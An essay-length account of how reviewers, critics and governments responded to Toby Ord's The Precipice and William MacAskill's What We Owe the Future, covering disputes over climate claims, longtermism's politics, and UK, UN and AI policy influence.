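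Chivers opened with a story from one of Ord's appendices. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American captain on Okinawa refused orders to launch nuclear missiles and sent two men to shoot the lieutenant at the next launch centre if he tried to launch without confirmation. Chivers wrote that he would probably not have been around to write his review if the captain had obeyed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *My review of Tom Chivers’ review of Toby Ord’s The Precipice*, objected that this close call was only alleged, and that overdramatic claims about uncertain events can backfire.

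Reviewers soon read *The Precipice* in light of Covid-19. The *New Yorker* wrote in a short notice in April that the book seemed "made for the present moment". Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* drew on interviews with Ord in early March and again once the virus had spread. Ord said that Covid-19 was not a plausible existential threat. He blamed the poor preparation on forgetting, since people mostly learn from errors while the last one still hurts. In July, the reviewer for the science magazine Undark (2020) found it "somewhat surreal" to read about the next billion years when it was hard to feel sure of reaching August. The reviewer also noted that the book never mentions Covid-19, presumably because Ord had finished it too early.

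The pandemic supported Ord's claim that governments neglect dangers that experts have predicted. It provided little evidence for or against his one in six estimate of total existential risk this century, because he puts the risk from natural pandemics at only one in 10,000. Readers who bought the book because of Covid-19 might easily have missed this.

Several reviewers wanted more discussion of politics. Undark complained that Ord spends only a few pages on whether nations can work together against these threats. In *Defending the far future*, a review for *Australian Book Review*, the philosopher Sparrow (2020) thought Ord's suggestions on nuclear war and engineered pandemics sensible but modest, and his advice on AI timid. Ord doesn't think a ban on a dangerous technology would work, because a few rogue actors could ignore it. Sparrow answered that they could ignore regulations too when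 profit or national interest was at stake. He also remarked that people who raise the alarm about new technologies often avoid threatening the companies that sponsor their conferences. That was a fair criticism of the book, but it applies less to Ord now that he favours a moratorium on superintelligence.

Reviewers also criticized Ord's treatment of climate change. Ord wrote that even 20 °C of warming would be an unparalleled tragedy but would probably not cause human extinction. Sparrow took little comfort from this, given the disasters that 1 °C had already brought. The environmental journalist John Gibbons, in The Irish Times, wrote that 4 to 6 °C would virtually wipe out farming, and he wasn't convinced that AI and biotechnology might be more dangerous than climate change. He praised the research but thought some of the conclusions owed as much to "earnest wishful thinking and techno-optimism"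 as to philosophy.

### How much should the living sacrifice?

Jim Holt reviewed *The Precipice* for *The New York Review of Books* in February 2021. He admired the book and its author, Toby Ord, who had pledged to live on £18,000 a year and give away the rest of his income. But he feared that Ord's reasoning would make people "moral slaves" to the future.

Holt assumes that every century of civilisation has the same value *V* and that the risk stays at one in six per century. Humanity can then expect to last about six centuries, so its future is worth 6*V*. (Thorstad's model gives 5*v* because it leaves out the century in which the catastrophe happens.) Permanently halving the risk raises the value to 12*V*, a gain of six centuries. A second halving adds 12 more centuries, and a third adds 24. If people gave up every dangerous technology and faced only the natural risk of one in 10,000,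 the future would be worth 10,000*V*. Each step costs more than the last but also gains more, so Holt finds no point at which to stop "short of bankruptcy".

This works only if people today can lower the risk in every later century. If they can lower it only in their own, they can gain at most the value of one century, as Thorstad showed. A society that ruined itself for safety would also leave its descendants poorly equipped to stay safe. In practice, Ord asks for very little. He suggests that the world spend at least as much on preventing its own destruction as it does on ice cream, about a hundred times what it spends now. Holt agrees that this would be cheap and reasonable, but he rightly objects that Ord offers no principle for deciding when humanity has spent enough.

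Holt prefers a reason for securing humanity's future that he takes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. If we learned that everyone would die in a hundred years, or that no more children would be born, looking for a cure for cancer or building fairer institutions would seem largely pointless. Much of the meaning of our lives therefore depends on other people coming after us. But this dependence weakens the further ahead we look. In the film *Annie Hall*, a boy refuses to do his homework because the universe will end in billions of years, and the audience laughs. Holt concludes that we should secure humanity's future far enough ahead for our own projects to make sense, and leave the rest to later generations.

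If the risk this century is close to one in six, Scheffler's reason already justifies most of what Ord recommends. It applies less well to slow dangers. Burying nuclear waste that will leak in 20,000 years doesn't make anyone's life today less meaningful, but most people would still think it wrong.

### Inspiring, or a waste of time

Oliver Burkeman reviewed *What We Owe the Future* for the *Guardian* on 25 August 2022 and called it "the most inspiring book on 'ethical living' I've ever read". He found it openly optimistic but realistic. The next day, in the *Wall Street Journal*, Barton Swaim complained of "highfalutin truisms, cockamamie analogies and complex discussions leading nowhere", and said MacAskill owed his readers an apology. Swaim was also mildly amused that "a 35-year-old lifelong campus-dweller" thought he knew enough to pronounce on the next million years. *City Journal*'s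 reviewer, who was also 35 and worked on a campus, thought that remark unfair.

The charge of arrogance doesn't fit the book very well. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, describes it at its best as "an exercise in not knowing", because MacAskill wants to keep choices open for people who may understand more than we do. The complaint about truisms is stronger, since many readers already favoured MacAskill's practical recommendations, such as clean energy and preparing for pandemics. Plant made much the same point in a philosophy journal. Burkeman seems to have read the book for its outlook on life and Swaim for its conclusions, which may explain much of their disagreement.

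Other reviewers disliked the arithmetic. *City Journal* quotes the philosopher Regina Rini, who called the book "actuarial science fiction" and "more clever than wise" in the *Times Literary Supplement*. Kathleen Stock, in *UnHerd*, thought its graphs and tables would appeal to technology entrepreneurs who dream of freezing their own heads. *City Journal*'s reviewer replied that societies make such calculations all the time. During the pandemic, governments had to weigh children's lost schooling against deaths among the vulnerable. This is a good defence of using numbers, but not of MacAskill's most disputed number, the count of people who may never exist. Julian Baggini was gentler in *Literary Review*. He noted that if 99 per cent of humanity died, there would still be 80 million people, as many as in about 2500 BC, with modern knowledge. He wondered whether the long run might therefore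 be fine, but said the coming century worried him.

Reviewers' political labels didn't predict their verdicts. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* asked what longtermism could offer people who want limited government and free markets, while AIER, a free-market think tank, judged MacAskill's book ambitious but poor. Piper, who writes from inside effective altruism, warned that his views were eccentric even within the movement.

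The longest attack from the left is *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*. It points out that "capitalism" appears only once in MacAskill's book, in the title of a work by the historian Eric Williams, who argued that slavery ended because it had stopped being profitable. MacAskill takes the story of the abolitionist Benjamin Lay from a biography by Marcus Rediker but leaves out what Rediker considers central, that Lay rejected the values of the marketplace along with slavery. The essay also objects that MacAskill cites another historian, Robin Blackburn, against Williams, although Blackburn has called his own findings consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis.

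The omission about Lay is a real fault because it makes a radical look like a single-issue campaigner. The point about Blackburn is weaker. Williams also argued that profits from slavery helped pay for the Industrial Revolution, and the Blackburn book the essay quotes ends in 1800, before Britain abolished the slave trade, so Blackburn may have been agreeing with Williams about the profits rather than about why abolition happened.

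### Could large numbers excuse harm?

Torres criticized longtermism as dangerous in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), describing it as a secular religion that justifies what elites already want. Torres developed the case in *Aeon* that autumn and in *Salon* when MacAskill's book came out. Much of the evidence comes from older texts. In 2002, for example, Bostrom wrote that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even disasters such as the Black Death and the Second World War were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

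Torres fears that someone who thinks this way could justify almost anything. Bostrom later calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. A ruler who believed this could kill a million people to achieve that reduction and still count a net gain of 99 million lives.

Peter Singer, whose arguments about poverty inspired effective altruism, had a similar worry. In 2013 he had co-written an essay with Beckstead in favour of preventing human extinction, but in a 2021 Project Syndicate column he warned against making this the overriding concern. He argued that doing so makes present problems "shrink" to almost nothing and makes almost any means of survival seem justified. He recalled that Marx's vision of communism had given Lenin and Stalin an excuse for their crimes. Singer didn't think any living longtermist would condone atrocities,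 but he pointed out that Marx hadn't foreseen Lenin's and Stalin's crimes.

Both authors reject this use of their ideas. Ord tells readers never to act without integrity, however much is at stake. MacAskill writes that the end doesn't always justify the means, and that calculations in favour of doing harm are almost never right in practice. Because they are uncertain which moral theory is right, both also give some weight to theories they don't fully believe, including those that forbid violating people's rights for the greater good. Their defenders add that any cause with high stakes can attract fanatics, and that people can care about the long term without being utilitarians.

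Moral uncertainty gives less protection than it seems to against letting the view with the largest numbers decide. *Moral Uncertainty*, by MacAskill, Ord and Bykvist, recommends multiplying the value each theory gives an act by the probability that the theory is correct, where theories can be compared. If someone gives the total view only a 1 per cent chance of being right, a hundred million lives on that view still count as a million, so it can still outweigh the others. The main protection therefore has to come from a firm rule against harming people. The authors defend that rule largely on practical grounds, because such calculations usually go wrong and one dishonest act can damage a whole cause's reputation. Someone who felt very sure of a calculation might think it was an exception.

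### Present injustice and rich donors

Torres also quotes a passage from Beckstead's thesis suggesting that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Beckstead reasoned that people in rich countries are more productive and innovate more, so saving them has larger effects on the future. The passage understandably offended people, although other things are far from equal, since saving a life costs much less in a poor country. In *Salon*, Torres asked whose future MacAskill had in mind, and whether it included indigenous peoples and the global South.

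Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), by Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, puts the problem in terms of budgets. Nobody would spend a quarter of the world's resources on stopping asteroids, but some spending is obviously sensible, and longtermism provides no way to decide how much. Money spent preparing for future pandemics can't also be used to treat people who are sick today. Kaspersen and Wallach worry that people will give up sure benefits now for speculative ones later.

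Longtermists can answer that future people are the most powerless group, since they can't vote, protest or bargain. They can also point to what effective altruists have done for the poor. According to Holt, members of Giving What We Can, the society Ord founded, had pledged more than $2 billion to charity, and their gifts for malaria nets had already saved more than two thousand lives. This shows that the same people can care about both causes, but donors still have to choose where each pound goes. Singer recommended reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people now, and thought that education and escape from poverty were as likely as almost anything to improve the future. His advice works well when the two aims coincide, but doesn't resolve cases where they conflict.

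Christine Emba, a *Washington Post* columnist, found the philosophy suspiciously convenient. City Journal quotes her as saying that people who don't yet exist "can't complain or criticize or interfere", which makes working on their behalf more pleasant than working with a community that might push back. MacAskill wants the living to act as trustees for the unborn. Trustees normally answer to somebody, but the unborn can't dismiss a trustee who uses their name to pursue a private interest.

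Kaspersen and Wallach suspect such an interest. They ask readers to imagine a billionaire developing a technology that does some harm today and might wipe out humanity later. The billionaire might fund thinkers who worry about the distant danger so that governments pay less attention to the present one. Kaspersen and Wallach think it is no coincidence that institutes studying the existential risks of AI get much of their money from people building it.

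MacAskill's dealings with the very rich made this suspicion more plausible. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* notes that Elon Musk promoted his book on Twitter. *What We Owe the Past* quotes text messages from March 2022 in which MacAskill told Musk that Sam Bankman-Fried might help him buy Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed that November. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* dates MacAskill's closeness to Bostrom's institute to 2012, when he became president of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

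Rich people's support for longtermism doesn't make it false, and the theory can cost them money. Someone who believed Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI would want much stricter control of AI companies. But donors can distort a field without corrupting anyone in it, by funding research on some questions and not others. Longtermists and their critics agree on more than their tone suggests. Kaspersen and Wallach complain that no international body oversees laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and Ord complains that the body behind the Biological Weapons Convention has four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's.

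The argument also became personal. Avital Balwit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), wrote that Torres had misdescribed longtermism and ignored the variety of views within it. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres reprinted her whole post, interspersed with rebuttals, and told readers that Balwit was defending her boss, Bostrom. Her job shows how small the field was, since many of the people best able to answer a criticism of Bostrom had worked with him, but it doesn't show that she was wrong.

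### Criticism from inside the field

In December 2021, two researchers in that field, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote about how small it was. They thought that studying global catastrophes was vital, but *Democratising Risk* argued that the field's most influential approach wasn't yet fit for the job and might even increase the danger.

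They called this the "techno-utopian approach" and said it combined the total view, strong longtermism, and transhumanism, the hope that technology will let people outgrow their biological limits. Few people hold all three beliefs. Yet the usual definition of existential risk depends on what counts as humanity's "potential". As a result, a small and unrepresentative group ends up deciding which futures count as disasters. Someone who would be content with a modest, stable civilisation on Earth might not mind an outcome that a transhumanist would call an existential catastrophe.

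Cremer and Kemp recommended studying how people might go extinct separately from which long-term future would be best. They also wanted researchers to learn from the wider study of disasters, where harm depends on how exposed and vulnerable a society is as well as on what hits it. A drought that passes almost unnoticed in one country can start a famine or a war in another. Because Ord's table lists each threat in its own row, it is easy to overlook dangers that come from several moderate shocks at once. Cremer and Kemp also wanted the public to have a say, for example through citizens' assemblies, before a few experts recommended drastic measures on everyone's behalf.

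*The Precipice* already answers some of this criticism. Ord gives moral grounds that don't depend on the total view, and under his Long Reflection humanity as a whole would decide what to do with its potential. Choosing to stay on Earth and remain human needn't count as a failure. He also discusses dangers, such as war between great powers, that make other catastrophes more likely. But the Long Reflection comes only after humanity is safe, and Cremer and Kemp were asking who decides, until then, which risks deserve money and which freedoms people should give up for protection.

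Voters in a democracy are also a narrow group compared with everyone who will ever live, and a citizens' assembly might well decide to spend nothing on the year 3000. Cremer and Kemp could reply that experts acting for future people have no better mandate than voters do, and have more reason to confuse those people's interests with their own.

The paper's reception gave some support to its argument. When Cremer and Kemp published it, they wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and that some colleagues had worried that it might offend funders. This is only their account, but in a field with so few donors, researchers may hold back criticism without anyone telling them to.

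### Fifteen degrees

Kemp was also one of the experts Torres approached for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article on longtermism and climate change, published on 22 November 2022. MacAskill had written that it was hard to see how even 7 to 10 °C of warming "could lead directly to civilisational collapse". His best guess was that farming would survive even 15 °C, because most regions would not get hot enough to kill crops. Setiya had already attacked this estimate.

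Timothy Lenton, a professor of climate science at the University of Exeter, told Torres that the claim about 15 °C was "complete nonsense", and that 3 °C would already cause major problems for farming and where people can live. Kemp said that 10 °C would cause a mass extinction in the long term, expose billions of people to lethal heat and displace billions. He called it "silly and simplistic" to rule out collapse because some places could still grow food. The biologist PZ Myers repeated Lenton's and Kemp's statements the next day in a furious blog post, *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022), which wrongly implied that MacAskill had called such warming acceptable.

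A reader's comment under Torres's article contains the most precise criticism of MacAskill's claim. The reader checked his source and found that it gives two temperature limits for maize. Heat of about 45 to 47 °C kills the plant, but only about 30 to 34 °C during flowering destroys nearly the whole harvest. MacAskill used the first limit, although a plant that survives without producing grain provides no food. Warming of 15 °C would raise the average temperature of the whole planet, winters and poles included, from about 14 °C to about 29 °C. Some agriculture might survive, perhaps in places that are now too cold for farming, but the limit MacAskill used doesn't show that it would survive in most regions.

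The same reader also thought Torres was unfair to longtermists more broadly in writing that nobody could read 80,000 Hours, John Halstead and others without getting a "rosy" picture of the climate crisis. The reader quoted the sources Torres had linked to. One says climate change could push millions into poverty and worsen other existential threats, and another says "lots of people will die". In *Climate change & longtermism*, the report he wrote as research for the book, Halstead (2022) argues that warming above 6 °C is less likely than people used to think and that even extreme warming wouldn't destroy agriculture worldwide. But he expects it to do great harm to the poorest countries. In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, a summary of the report, he adds that many of them may end up poorer than they are today.

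Some of the anger came from the longtermists' focus on whether civilisation could recover. To most other people, a calm sentence about farming after 15 °C of warming sounds indifferent to everyone who would die. Kemp's objection holds regardless of tone, because a civilisation can collapse through war, disease and mass migration while crops still grow. MacAskill's word "directly" allows for such indirect causes, but few readers would notice it.

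Torres's other allegation, about the five climate experts in MacAskill's acknowledgements, turned out much worse for Torres. The *Bulletin* asked about it before publication, and MacAskill's team said it had consulted four of the five. The magazine printed the allegation anyway, with an editor's note giving the team's side, and then repeated it on Twitter. One scientist whom MacAskill had thanked explained there that Torres had received no reply because the request focused on one quotation, minor in the context of the book, and seemed like a trap. The scientist still considered some of Torres's criticisms of longtermism thoughtful.

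MacAskill says in his acknowledgements that his advisers don't necessarily endorse his claims, so the list of their names doesn't show that they agreed with the sentence about crops. The dispute over the list drew attention away from Lenton's and Kemp's objections.

The *Bulletin* refused to correct the article or apologise. Six days after publication, it promoted the article in its newsletter under the label "Opinion" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Whether longtermists take climate change seriously enough is a matter of opinion, but the magazine could have checked a factual question by asking five particular people whether MacAskill's team had consulted them.

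## Did the books influence governments and the United Nations?

Governments and the United Nations took up some of Ord's language after 2020, and Britain made a few reforms that resemble ones he had argued for, but it is much harder to show that *The Precipice* caused any of this. A quotation is weak evidence, because a politician may only want a good line. A request for advice shows that officials thought someone worth hearing, but they may ignore what they hear. If they adopt the person's wording, the ideas have probably had more influence, unless officials use the words to mean something else. The best evidence would be a decision that officials wouldn't have made without the book, and no clear case has come to light.

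Ord had also spent years advising governments and other bodies, including the British prime minister's office and the World Bank, before *The Precipice* came out. The book appeared in the same month as Britain's first lockdown, so later changes in disaster planning may have resulted more from Covid-19 than from Ord's writing.

### A line in a speech

The most prominent quotation of Ord came from Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2021. Johnson said that mammal species last about a million years on average and that humanity has been around for about 200,000, which would make us sixteen in an eighty-year life. He said we know roughly how to drive and how to unlock the drinks cabinet (*PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, 2021). He then quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as saying that "we are just old enough to get ourselves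 into serious trouble". Ord compares humanity to an adolescent in *The Precipice*, although Johnson didn't name the book.

Johnson's speech was about climate change. The Glasgow climate conference, COP26, was less than two months away, and he wanted other countries to promise more on "coal, cars, cash and trees". He hoped the conference would be humanity's sixteenth birthday, when it would choose to grow up. Ord rates unaligned AI about a hundred times as dangerous as climate change, but Johnson mentioned AI only once, along with robots, as a way to produce more food. He did not mention Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk.

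The quotation shows that Johnson or a speechwriter knew Ord's work and liked the image, but not that Ord changed Johnson's mind about anything. In 2019, before the book came out, Britain had committed to net zero emissions by 2050, and Johnson had voiced worries about technology to the same assembly, asking whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink eyed terminators".

### A plan for £8.26 million

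In October 2020 the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, appointed a committee to examine how the country assesses and plans for disasters. Ord sent it a plan for reform, *Three lines of defence*. The paper opens with the argument from *The Precipice* that there was "very roughly" a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. An annex reprints the book's full table of estimates, noting that they were rough personal figures and that other experts would differ. The book's estimates therefore reached Parliament, though it is unclear whether anyone there used them.

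The plan came from business, where companies often separate the people who manage a risk from those who oversee them, and have independent auditors check both. Eight small units in government departments would manage the extreme risks closest to each department's work. One of them, with three staff and £260,000 a year, would cover AI. A new deputy national security adviser, with an office of ten more people, would be answerable for the whole system, and an independent National Extreme Risks Institute with a staff of 13 would audit it. Ord put the cost at £8.26 million a year, half for the new bodies and half for their first projects. More than half of the project money, £2.19 million, was for AI, which also accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's one-in-six estimate.

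Little of the plan depended on *The Precipice*. Ord took his criticisms of the existing system from a paper by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and specialists there and at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had costed the projects. The book supplied the argument for urgency, but a weaker argument would have justified the plan. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost Britain over £300 billion in 2020 alone. A scheme costing £8.26 million would pay for itself if it lowered that year's chance of another disaster on the same scale by one in 36,000. A Treasury official could accept this without believing that the existential risk was anywhere near one in six, or being concerned about people born after 2100.

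Ord told the committee that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million, roughly 60 per cent of a year's cost, and that about twenty experts had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies. That would have made the scheme cheap to try. It would also have let the people and donors warning about these dangers help staff and fund the institute that judged the government's response. Ord set out the scheme again in an FHI working paper, *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* (2021).

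In June Ord took it to a wider audience with Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who had both worked in government and now ran a think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) kept the three lines of defence but put a Chief Risk Officer in charge instead of a deputy national security adviser. It mostly discussed "extreme risks", which include existential risks but also disasters from which the world would recover, such as one that killed a tenth of humanity. A box near the front gave Ord's one-in-six estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe.

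On AI, Ord and colleagues wanted the government to:

- track progress in AI and its effects on society, for £600,000 a year;
- bring in more technical experts, for £1.5 million a year;
- stress-test AI systems throughout their working lives, for £200,000 a year;
- give researchers free computing power for AI safety and socially useful projects, for £35 million a year;
- promise to keep AI out of the systems that command and control nuclear weapons;
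- change the defence ministry's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, which was so demanding that no weapon under development would have met it.

They warned that human-level AI would be an extreme risk if it didn't share human values. But most of these measures would also have helped against ordinary accidents and misuse, so ministers could have adopted them without accepting the argument in *The Precipice*.

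The change Ord and colleagues recommended to the Treasury's rules was closer to longtermist philosophy. The Treasury discounts future costs and benefits by 3.5 per cent a year, so a benefit thirty years away counts for a little over a third of its full value. Ord and colleagues wanted to remove the part of the discount that reflects only a preference for having good things sooner. MacAskill had also objected to discounting for that reason.

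### What the Lords took up

The House of Lords committee published its findings in December 2021 as *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. It also wanted a Government Chief Risk Officer to head an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, which would set standards and audit the government's preparations. The committee criticised the Treasury's discounting for favouring short-term gains, but it recommended a target for spending on resilience rather than a new discount rate.

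This looks like influence, and Ord's circle was certainly close to the committee. Three of its twelve members declared links with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Lord Rees had co-founded it, and Lords Browne and Triesman were visiting researchers. Rees and Browne also endorsed *Future Proof* during the inquiry. Piers Millett and Cassidy Nelson of FHI, two of the specialists who worked on *Future Proof*, gave evidence in person.

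But Rees was alarmed long before *The Precipice*. In a 2003 book, he gave civilisation no better than an even chance of getting through the century. The House of Lords committee also received 99 written submissions, of which Ord's was one, and heard evidence from 85 people in person. Just before proposing a Chief Risk Officer, the committee quotes several witnesses who had asked for an independent body, including the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the former minister Oliver Letwin, but it does not quote Ord. Letwin argued that a minister for resilience would never have the rank to make the Chancellor spend money on something that wasn't happening. He had also endorsed *Future Proof*, so its ideas may have reached the committee through him, but he had written his own book about disasters too. "Chief risk officer" is also a common job title in banks and insurance companies.

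The committee defined extreme risk much more loosely than Ord and his colleagues had. Its definition covers any risk, including a regional one, that would do widespread damage to society and stop the government from achieving its main objectives. One case study is a reservoir in Derbyshire, where heavy rain in 2019 broke part of the dam's spillway and 1,500 people had to leave their homes. Planning for dam failures is sensible, but it has little to do with the loss of humanity's future. Although the inquiry heard evidence about AI, none of the committee's 59 conclusions and recommendations is about it.

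The committee and Ord also disagreed about the purpose of preparation. The committee wanted the government to spend less effort on forecasting particular disasters and more on general resilience, including volunteers, better public information and stronger local planning. This is a reasonable way to prepare for unpredictable shocks, provided that there are survivors who can recover. Ord was mainly worried about permanent catastrophes, which have to be prevented because recovery is impossible. A brochure telling households what to do in an emergency would help in a power cut, and perhaps in a pandemic, but not if an AI had permanently taken control.

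### What the government did

Ministers replied in March 2022 in the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). They agreed with the "spirit" of the committee's findings, accepted many of the recommendations and rejected two. They promised only to consider a Chief Risk Officer, and feared that a badly designed change might make the people already responsible for managing risks less accountable. They also said that officials had identified many of the same improvements separately, through their own reviews and the National Audit Office's study of Covid-19 planning. This is plausible, because the official risk register had estimated before the pandemic that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in Britain, and by 2022 officials could see that mistake without help from philosophers.

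While ministers were still working on a national resilience strategy, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* recommended the costed proposals in *Future Proof* as one source of ideas for it.

The UK Government (2022) published its Resilience Framework on 19 December. It created a Head of Resilience, a Resilience Directorate and an annual statement to Parliament, and promised that every risk would have a clear owner. The framework had no Chief Risk Officer and no three lines of defence, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the UK Government’s National Resilience Framework*. The think tank had argued for both. It thought the Head of Resilience might come to play a role similar to a Chief Risk Officer's, but only with real powers of oversight and a duty to report to an independent institute as well as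 to ministers. In a Lords debate the next month, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the government's spokesperson cited the new post as a sign of progress.

| Subject | Ord and colleagues, 2021 | Lords committee, December 2021 | Government, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in charge | Chief Risk Officer | Government Chief Risk Officer | Head of Resilience |
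| Independent audit | National Extreme Risks Institute | Office for Preparedness and Resilience | promised to consider the Lords' proposal |
| National risk assessment | cover future and improbable risks better | look five years ahead, and fifteen for some risks | looks five years ahead for some risks |
| Treasury spending | lower the discount rate | set a target for resilience | agreed with investing in resilience in principle |
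| AI | six requests | no recommendation | less prominent than the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted |

The government decision Ord is most likely to have influenced concerns the national risk assessment, a confidential document in which officials rank the dangers facing the country. It used to cover only the next two years. Ord and colleagues complained that it neglected future and improbable risks. Six months later the committee asked for a longer view, and the government extended the horizon to five years for some risks. But several hundred people had contributed to the government's review of the assessment, and the Royal Academy of Engineering had carried out a separate review. Five years is also short for Ord's purposes, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted 15 to 25 years for catastrophic and existential risks that build up slowly.

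A change in vocabulary is easier to find. The government's March 2021 review of security and foreign policy promised to prepare for "low-probability, catastrophic-impact" events, a phrase *Future Proof* quotes with approval. Yet Ord had told the Lords committee that existential risks "are not low in their probability". If ministers took the phrase from people like him, they kept his view of how bad the disasters could be but dropped his claim about their probability, which was what made his book alarming.

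British officials seem to have agreed with Ord mainly on points that an ordinary insurer would also have accepted. Their agreement may still have been useful. Before the pandemic, he and his colleagues had few ready-made proposals for civil servants, but by the summer of 2021 they had a costed list. Ministers who want to act in a crisis often take up whatever proposals are available. But the list came from years of work at two universities, and Covid-19 prompted the ministers' interest, so *The Precipice* probably helped most by making Ord known to politicians.

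### The Charter and the Common Agenda

The UN Development Programme printed a short essay by Ord on existential risks in its 2020 *Human Development Report*, and he contributed again to the 2021/2022 report. He also advised the office of UN Secretary-General António Guterres.

In September 2021, the month of Johnson's speech, Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*. Its many proposed reforms included a declaration on future generations, a special envoy to represent them, and a regular report on global risks. He also called for an effort to define and identify "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks".

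This wording is the strongest sign that Ord's field influenced the UN. Researchers at FHI and in Cambridge sorted risks this way, and a drafter unfamiliar with their work would be less likely to use the three adjectives together. The wording is weaker evidence that *The Precipice* itself had an influence, because the same words could have come from Ord's advice, Bostrom's papers or the Cambridge researchers. Diplomats had also been using "existential" in a looser sense for years. Guterres called climate change a direct existential threat in 2018, and leaders of low-lying islands use the word for the loss of their own countries.

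UN officials have said that the concern for future generations came from the organisation's Charter. The first aim in the 1945 Charter is "to save succeeding generations from the scourge of war". In 1987 a UN commission defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs, and in 1997 UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations. So the officials have a good case. The Charter explains why a declaration on future generations seemed natural for the UN to adopt, though not why a document in 2021 called for better definitions of existential risk.

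The pandemic also influenced Guterres's proposals. Member states asked him for recommendations in September 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, when Covid-19 was spreading and no vaccine was in general use. Several of his proposals, such as a standing arrangement for responding to global emergencies, address failures that the pandemic had just exposed.

The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Future Generations on 22 September 2024, exactly three years after Johnson's speech, as an annex to a longer agreement, the Pact for the Future. Governments defined future generations as all those that don't yet exist and will inherit the planet, and promised to take their interests into account. They also warned in the pact of "rising catastrophic and existential risks". Such language remained after negotiations among 193 countries, any of which could have pressed to remove it.

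Neither document is legally binding, though, and each government can decide what its promises require. A minister could honour the declaration by reducing the national debt or planting trees. Richard Gowan, who follows the UN for the International Crisis Group, doubted that diplomats had changed how they think. His doubt seems justified until someone can name a vote or a budget that the new language changed.

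### AI policy since 2023

Most of these events came too early for *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, to have affected them. Johnson's speech, *Future Proof*, the Lords inquiry and *Our Common Agenda* all date from 2021. Guterres proposed the declaration on future generations eleven months before the book came out. The book might later have made some negotiators more sympathetic to the declaration, but only the timing connects the two. The same is true of Britain's Resilience Framework, which came out three months after the book's British edition but had been in preparation since 2021.

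The books might have mattered most in AI policy, since governments did little about catastrophic AI risk until after both were published. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to a new taskforce on advanced AI and turned it into the AI Safety Institute. That November Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain now had officials who tracked progress in AI and tested the leading systems, much as *Future Proof* had recommended, with far more money than Ord and his colleagues had asked for.

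The order of events is evidence against the books' influence on AI policy. Ministers had had *Future Proof* for eighteen months when they issued a Resilience Framework that gave AI less prominence than the report's authors wanted. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. That spring, prominent AI scientists and the heads of the leading companies said publicly that AI might cause human extinction, and the government acted within months. It seems far more likely that the technology, and warnings from the people building it, changed ministers' minds than that *The Precipice* did.

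*What We Owe the Future* is an even less likely cause, since MacAskill had played down the danger of an AI takeover in it.

Ord's circle had some influence through the people it trained. Jade Leung, who contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, later became chief technology officer of the government's institute. But Leung was studying AI governance at FHI before *The Precipice* appeared, so FHI deserves more of the credit than the book.

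Particular policies are just as hard to attribute to the books. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Ord and colleagues had wanted Britain to take the lead on a stricter rule, but they noted that an official American commission had already recommended something similar in March 2021. Military planners also had their own reasons not to want a computer to be able to start a nuclear war.

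When governments refer to an AI catastrophe, they usually mean something much smaller than Ord does. In December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, the UK Government listed "malign AI use-cases" among the threats to the country in its first annual statement on resilience. That phrase describes people misusing AI, whereas Ord's one-in-ten estimate is for AI with the wrong goals. California's 2025 AI safety law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Legislators can support such a law without any view about humanity's long-term potential.

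## Did the books change what the public thought or whom the movement recruited?

Most readers leave no record of how a book affected them, so the limited evidence about the wider public comes from sales, opinion polls and surveys of effective altruists. It suggests that neither book made longtermism familiar to many people. The effect on recruitment is harder to judge, because a small movement can gain a lot from a few hundred readers, too few to show up in a national poll.

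### Sales and a bestseller list

No reliable sales figures or full list of translations are publicly available for either book. *Copies sold of What We Owe the Future* is a request on the Effective Altruism Forum for even a rough number, or a way to estimate one. The best sign of strong sales is that MacAskill's book reached number seven on the *New York Times* list of hardcover non-fiction, so its American publisher can call it "An Instant New York Times Bestseller". No comparable ranking is known for *The Precipice*.

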